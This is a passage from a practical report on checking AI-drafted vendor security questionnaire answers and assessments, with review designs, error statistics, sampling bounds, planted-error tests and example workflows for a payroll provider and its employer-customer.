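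SecurityPal's *Who is a Review Owner?* gives a default review cycle of 180 days. If 5% of answers go out of date each year, about 1.2% of answers in a library on that cycle are wrong at any time, or about two in a 170-answer questionnaire. Vanta's rollout guide suggests 300 answers for the first month. Reviewing that many twice a year, at 15 minutes each, takes 150 hours a year. SecurityPal also lets users record a review for many answers in one action, which could renew all 300 dates without anyone reading an answer. A provider can move its backups the day after a review, so whoever changes a system should immediately mark the answers about it as expired.

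### Quoted passages and lists of exceptions

For questions outside the library, the tool can draft an answer only if it quotes a supporting passage. A person then judges whether the passage supports the answer. If the tool finds no such passage, it returns "no evidence found". At the vendor, that result goes to the person who runs the control. At the customer, an assessor searches the documents again and then asks the vendor.

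Quotations don't show what the search missed. Fox, Markham and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence*, studied a similar problem in medicine by removing, adding or altering one fact in each of a set of consultation notes. They then tested whether a model given the transcript scored the flawed note below its correct version, which guessing would achieve half the time. Across eight designs, the models succeeded in 79% to 94% of cases for additions and alterations, but in only 50% to 63% for omissions.

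Rewording the instructions and taking votes didn't solve the problem. Having the software first list the facts in the transcript and then look for each one in the note helped, but the better of two such methods still flagged only 36.9% of the notes with omissions and wrongly flagged 6.2% of the sound ones.

An assessor can apply the same idea by listing the accountant's exceptions, the suppliers the accountant excluded and the controls the customer must run, then checking that the draft addresses each one. For a single SOC 2 report, the assessor can write this list by hand. People may also be better than models at catching omissions, since Fox and colleagues cite a study in which physicians caught planted omissions about as often as other errors.

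### Routing by tier and question type

Routing sends each output to full review, sampling or no review, based on the vendor's tier and the kind of question. It saves the most time of the designs here, but it fails when a vendor is in the wrong tier or when reviewers rely on the tool's own warnings to choose what to read.

Vanta's *Collaborating on Questionnaires* describes two ways to approve questionnaire answers. A company can name an approver, who reviews and approves each answer. It can also turn on a setting, still in preview, that marks every AI answer as "Approved" unless the software has flagged it. Another setting marks the questionnaire "Complete" once all its answers are approved. With both settings on and no flags, a questionnaire could be marked complete, with every answer recorded as approved, without anyone reading them.

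In its announcement, Vanta promises "No more clicking through responses that don't need changes", but reviewers check responses to find out which ones need changes. The documentation shows that companies can skip the check, but it doesn't show how many do. Other product pages are more cautious. Vanta recommends reserving approval for subject-matter experts, and Vendorful's *Assigning Q&A Reviewers* recommends that a person review all responses before submission.

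*Speed Up Vendor Reviews with AI Vendor Questionnaire Summaries* (Elmi, 2025) promotes Drata software that summarises vendors' answers for assessors so that teams can "breeze past the low-risk ones". The post gives no test results. Like RSM's proposal that staff read only unfavourable answers, this approach would leave the false passes unread.

Reviewers can miss errors if they read only what software flags. *Reducing SNAP Payment Errors at Lower Cost With AI* (2026) simulated reviews in SNAP, the US food assistance programme. In one scenario, the AI flagged 60% of the errors it could detect. Reviewing only flagged cases brought 17 jurisdictions to their target, and adding ordinary review raised that to 25. Ordinary review still helped when the AI flagged every error it could detect, raising the number from 21 to 27, because the AI couldn't detect some kinds of error. The simulation used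 assumed rates, but an employer faces the same problem if its tool can't recognise an untested control.

### A human rating before the tool's

In this design, the assessor reads the evidence and records a rating with a short reason. The software locks that rating before showing the tool's rating. If the two differ, the assessor reopens the evidence and explains which rating should stand.

The employer can catch ratings that are too low this way, and the pairs of ratings also show whether the tool's cut-off suits the employer's standards. However, the assessor still does much of the work the tool was supposed to save. Most companies would reasonably limit the design to the overall rating and a few important controls. The design fails if the assessor has already read the tool's summary, or abandons a sound rating to avoid writing an explanation.

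### A second reviewer

For a high-risk vendor, a second person can check the same outputs. If the two reviewers' catch rates are d₁ and d₂, and their misses are unrelated, together they find

share found = 1 − (1 − d₁)(1 − d₂)

Two reviewers who each catch 70% of errors would find 1 − 0.3 × 0.3, or 91%. If both have the same catch rate d, and their misses have a correlation of ρ, the result is

share found = 1 − (1 − d)² − ρ × d × (1 − d)

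In Roman and colleagues' trial, the tool had 11 false passes among its 94 passes. The table shows what a second check of all 94 would add, at the earlier price of $15 a check:

| Correlation between misses | Found by both reviewers together | Extra false passes found | Cost of each extra one |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 91% | 2.3 | $610 |
| 0.5 | 80.5% | 1.2 | about $1,220 |
| 1 | 70% | 0 | No extra ones found |

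A second reviewer makes sense mainly where a false pass would do serious harm. The two reviewers are likely to miss the same problems if both read only the passage the tool quoted, or if the second sees the first one's verdict. The second reviewer should start from the full documents and record a verdict before the two compare notes. Otherwise, each may read less carefully because the other is also checking.

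### A second model as checker

A second model costs much less than a second person. In *How Well Does AI Peer Review Work?*, Litvak (2026) planted 100 errors in ten psychology papers and ran eleven AI systems on them. The best system caught 71, at about four cents per error, and the worst caught 30. Together, the systems caught 93, and the seven errors they all missed were omissions. If their misses had been unrelated, they would almost certainly have caught all 100.

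More findings also give people more to read. The best system made 512 comments on the ten papers, and Litvak didn't measure how many were wrong. In *To Err Is Human* (2025), a checker of AI research papers reported 316 mistakes, and people confirmed 263 of them (83%). The checker also found 60% of 90 planted mistakes.

A second model is less useful for confirming that a draft is right. Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, had models choose the better of two responses. Three leading models from OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI were each right 91% to 93% of the time, but their errors had a correlation of 0.56. All three made the same error 7.7 times as often as they would have if their errors were unrelated. Hossain and colleagues convert this into an effective number of independent judges:

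effective number = n / (1 + (n − 1) × ρ)

These three models are equivalent to 1.4 independent ones. Two checkers that each catch 70% of errors, with misses correlated this strongly, would together find about 79% of errors, compared with 91% if their misses were independent.

In that test, models from different companies shared about as many errors as models from the same company, so choosing another company's model didn't solve the problem. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) found a similar pattern in 71 models' answers to multiple-choice questions. When two models were both wrong, they gave the same wrong answer 60% of the time, compared with 33% by chance, and more accurate models agreed on their errors more often. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) also found shared errors between language models and a different type of AI judge.

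Disagreement between models is a good reason for human review, as Chejarla's results suggest, but agreement is much weaker evidence that review is unnecessary. An employer can sensibly let a second model add items to the assessor's list but not remove any, and give that model a different document to start from.

Vanta's *Vendor AI Answers* describes a design in which the customer's tool drafts the vendor's answers from documents the vendor uploads. The vendor can edit the drafts before submitting them, and the customer also sees AI answers based on those documents. This saves both sides time, but if a payroll provider submits the drafts unread, the employer assessing it receives its own tool's reading of the provider's access policy as the provider's attestation. The documentation advises customers to encourage vendors to check each answer.

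#### The Cloud Security Alliance's automated grades

The Cloud Security Alliance (2025) uses a language model to grade the CAIQ self-assessment questionnaires that cloud providers submit to its public STAR registry. The service, Valid-AI-ted, scores each answer against the Alliance's guidance and sends the scores privately to the provider. A provider that passes gets a badge. Members can submit as often as they like, while others pay $595 and can revise and resubmit up to ten times.

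The launch announcement calls the validation "objective, accurate, and rapid" but includes no test results. It describes checking the quality of the answers but doesn't mention comparing them with records of what the provider does. A provider could therefore raise its score by describing its access reviews more fully, without carrying out the missing review.

Reavis (2025), the Alliance's chief executive, wrote in *Valid-AI-ted* that buyers would soon filter vendors by score, but this was a plan rather than a report of current practice. According to the Cloud Security Alliance's *Security, Trust, Assurance & Risk (STAR) Program*, the grading is optional for an ordinary Level 1 self-assessment. Level 2 of the Alliance's separate programme for AI services requires third-party assurance and a questionnaire that has passed through Valid-AI-ted. An employer can treat the badge as a sign that the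 answers are reasonably complete, but would still need the SOC 2 report to learn about the missing quarter.

### Random samples of unchecked outputs

The company will use some outputs without checking them, so it needs to know how often they are wrong. At the end of each month, software picks outputs at random from one category, such as "control met" for low-tier vendors. An assessor then checks each one against the full documents, not just the passage the tool quoted.

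If a sample of n outputs contains no errors, the 95% upper bound on the error rate is the value of p for which

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, which gives p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n)

If a sample of n items contains no errors, the 95% upper bound on the true error rate is about 3/n. If the true rate were higher than the bound, a sample would contain no errors less than 5% of the time. When the checker finds only a share d of errors, the bound has to be divided by d.

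| Outputs sampled | Upper bound, no errors found | Same, if the checker catches 70% | Upper bound, one error found |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30 | 9.5% | 13.6% | 14.9% |
| 60 | 4.9% | 7.0% | 7.7% |
| 100 | 3.0% | 4.2% | 4.7% |
| 300 | 1.0% | 1.4% | 1.6% |

The last column assumes reliable checking. At 15 minutes each, 60 checks take 15 hours and 300 take 75 hours. A small team can collect the larger sample over several months, as long as the tool stays the same.

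The bounds hold only for random samples from the category in question. Sixty passes prove little if an assessor picked them because they looked easy or if they all came from one well-run vendor. Clustered errors also make a sample less informative than its size suggests. Sampling itself removes few errors, since checking 60 of 3,000 outputs would find at most about 2% of the errors.

#### Moving between full checks and samples

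Manufacturers have long had rules for switching between full inspection and sampling. *A Criterion to Limit Inspection Effort in Continuous Sampling Plans* (1958) describes one, H. F. Dodge's CSP-1. An inspector examines every unit until *i* in a row are free of defects, then examines only a random fraction *f* of units. After finding a defect, the inspector goes back to examining every unit. *MIL-STD-1916*, a US military standard, also requires a return to full inspection if production stops for more than three operating days or the product's configuration changes.

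For drafts, the company might require 60 correct outputs in a row and then check 10%. If errors occur independently, the long-run share that people check is

share checked = f / (f + (1 − f) × (1 − p × d)ⁱ)

| Tool's error rate | Share checked by perfect reviewers | Share checked by reviewers who catch 70% |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 17% | 14% |
| 5% | 71% | 49% |
| 11.7%, as for passes in Roman and colleagues' trial | 99% | 95% |

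The rule adapts well to the quality of the tool, because a poor tool rarely produces 60 outputs without an error. But if reviewers miss errors, the tool looks better than it is and the rule gives them less to check. The company therefore needs to measure the reviewers' catch rate separately.

### Planted errors

To measure the catch rate, a coordinator who does no reviewing takes drafts from old, settled files and introduces errors. The coordinator might relabel a Type I report as Type II, attach the report to another product, or delete an exception. The coordinator then puts these drafts in the normal review queue and counts how many of the errors the reviewers find. Reviewers should know that some drafts are altered, but not which ones.

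The coordinator also has to keep the altered drafts out of real use. A planted false answer that reaches a customer is an untrue attestation, so respondents should get their altered drafts in closed questionnaires that the system can't send.

If reviewers find 14 of 20 planted errors, the estimated catch rate is 70%, with a 95% interval from about 46% to 88%. Finding 35 of 50 narrows the interval to about 55% to 82%. Twenty planted errors may be enough for a practical decision. In the earlier example, where a wrong pass would cost $500, checking was worthwhile at any catch rate above about 26%, and even the wider interval is entirely above that.

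The share of planted errors that reviewers catch can also be used to estimate how many real errors remain. If the same reviewers find seven real errors and catch 70% of the planted ones, there were probably about 7 / 0.7 = 10 real errors, so about three are still in the files. This assumes that the planted errors are as hard to find as the real ones, which is difficult to arrange. Litvak's first set was far too easy for the models, and making it harder required deleting text as well as inserting mistakes. A test without omissions would probably overstate how well reviewers protect the employer.

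The company should also record whether reviewers opened the evidence. In *Counting the Bandages*, an AI reviewer caught none of the planted defects when it couldn't look anything up, 32% with one lookup, 48% with three and all of them with nine. Human assessors will have different rates, but the company could also compare its own reviewers' catch rates by number of lookups.

Rechecking real work is a useful addition. The standards body ASTM (2021) calls this "checking inspection", in which someone assesses how effective inspectors were by sampling units they had already fully examined. In a vendor review, a second assessor would recheck some of the drafts that the first had accepted.

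An "AI accuracy" dashboard like the one Drata's *AI Questionnaire Assistance* advertises can't replace these tests if it only counts reviewers' corrections.

### Records that make an error traceable

A record of a check needs more than a name and a date. For each output that leaves the company or supports a decision, the system should keep:

- the question, the original draft and the final text
- the documents the tool searched, their versions and the passages it quoted
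- the model, the instructions and search settings, and the date of the run
- the evidence the reviewer opened, and the reason for any override
- the person who approved the output, and when

The date matters because a model's name may not identify its version. Litvak notes that providers update several models without changing their names, and that the two commercial tools in his test displayed no version number. A customer should ask its seller for notice of changes. The customer can also rerun 50 questions with settled answers each month and investigate if the number of correct answers shifts.

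If an employer finds one pass based only on a policy, it can use these records to search for all the others. Software can collect most of the information, but storing it creates another copy of the vendor's confidential documents, which needs its own access limits and deletion date. A log can show that a reviewer opened page 60, but not that they understood it. Sharma also advises time limits on exceptions, so the record of an exception should include an end date.

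### The payroll provider's workflow

The respondent's workflow combines the library, quoted passages, routing and sampling.

| Step | Who acts | What they do | What stops the process |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Permission and scope | Respondent | Confirms which product the questions cover and that the tool may process the customer's questionnaire | A confidentiality agreement forbids it |
| 2. Draft | Respondent, using the tool | Copies current library answers to exact matches; drafts the rest with quotations | The tool finds no evidence, or the library answer has expired |
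| 3. Routing | Respondent | Sends new answers, and all statements about certifications, incidents and tests, to the people who run the controls; adds a random sample of copied answers | A control has no owner |
| 4. Check | Control owner | Compares each answer with current records | The records contradict the draft |
| 5. Approval | Head of security | Reads the corrections, the gaps and the statements that customers rely on most | Anything remains unresolved |
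| 6. Sending | Respondent | Sends the approved text and files the record | The text has changed since approval |

Suppose the answer "every quarter" has expired. The engineer who owns it opens the review records, finds three for the past year and changes the answer to "Our policy requires quarterly reviews, but we have records for only three of the last four." The head of security can refuse to send the questionnaire if someone in sales restores the old wording. The respondent also checks its records of sent answers and sends a correction to any other customers who received the old one.

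In an invented example, 110 of a questionnaire's 170 questions match the library, and 15 of those matches concern certifications, incidents or tests. The tool drafts answers to another 40 questions and finds no evidence for the remaining 20. People check these 75 answers and a sample of ten others, which takes about 21 hours instead of the 42.5 needed for all 170. If the library takes 150 hours of work a year, the workflow saves time from the eighth questionnaire each year. About one of the 85 unread answers would still be out of date. If the document were an insurance application, people should check every answer.

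### The employer's workflow

The assessor first needs permission to give the vendor's documents to the tool. Vendors usually share SOC 2 reports under a confidentiality agreement, and uploading one to a hosted tool may pass it to both the tool's seller and the company that runs the model. The assessor should confirm that the agreement allows this and that the seller's contract covers storage, deletion and use of the documents for training. If the vendor refuses, a person can read the report, or the assessor's employer can run a model on its own machines once it has measured that model's errors.

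| Step | Who acts | What they do | What stops the process |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Permission | Assessor | Gets the provider's agreement to the upload, in writing if the contract is unclear | No permission for the tool |
| 2. Tier | Assessor, not the manager who wants the service | Compares the intake form with the draft contract | The two disagree about the data |
| 3. First reading | Assessor | Reads the SOC 2 opinion, scope and table of tests; lists exceptions; records a provisional rating | The report covers the wrong product or period |
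| 4. Draft | Assessor, using the tool | Obtains a verdict and quotation for each control, then a proposed rating; has a second model add possible contradictions | The tool can't read a document |
| 5. Comparison | Assessor | Checks every verdict against the evidence and the list of exceptions; explains any difference in ratings | The draft omits a listed exception |
| 6. Second check | Second assessor | Checks the controls that protect bank details without seeing the first verdicts | The two assessors disagree |
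| 7. Finding | Assessor | Asks the provider about the missing quarter and sets a date for the repair | No adequate reply |
| 8. Decision | Manager with authority | Reads the findings, gaps and ratings; approves, adds conditions or refuses | A condition for the start date remains unmet |

Here the assessor knows about the missing quarter before seeing the tool's "control met" finding. The manager could approve the provider on condition that it completes an access review before receiving any bank details and sends its records each quarter afterwards. Payroll can't go live until the assessor has seen the first record.

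If the first reading takes four hours and each of the 170 comparisons takes five minutes, the assessor needs about 18 hours. A second assessor's check of 20 controls, at 15 minutes each, adds five hours. These times are planning assumptions, and five minutes per comparison is realistic only because the assessor has already read the important parts of the report. An employer with only one assessor could borrow a second from its internal audit or security team.

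### When full checking starts again

In both workflows, someone must be able to suspend sampling without asking the people who benefit from faster reviews. The employer can give this power to the tool's owner, and the provider can give it to the head of security.

| Event | Who should notice | What people check in full |
|---|---|---|
| New model, instructions or search settings | The tool's owner, from the seller's notice or the monthly rerun | Every category of output from that tool |
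| New type or format of document | The respondent or assessor who loads it | Every output that draws on it |
| Error in a random sample | The person checking the sample | That category, including earlier outputs back to the last clean sample |
| Low catch rate on planted errors | The coordinator | Accepted outputs again, with a different reviewer or more time |

Sampling resumes after 60 correct outputs in a row in the affected category. In the payroll review, the assessor already checks every verdict, so these events mainly affect the provider's copied answers and the employer's low-tier vendors. An error that could cause serious harm also calls for a search of past files. *MIL-STD-1916* similarly requires inspection of everything produced since the last good unit when sampling finds a critical defect.
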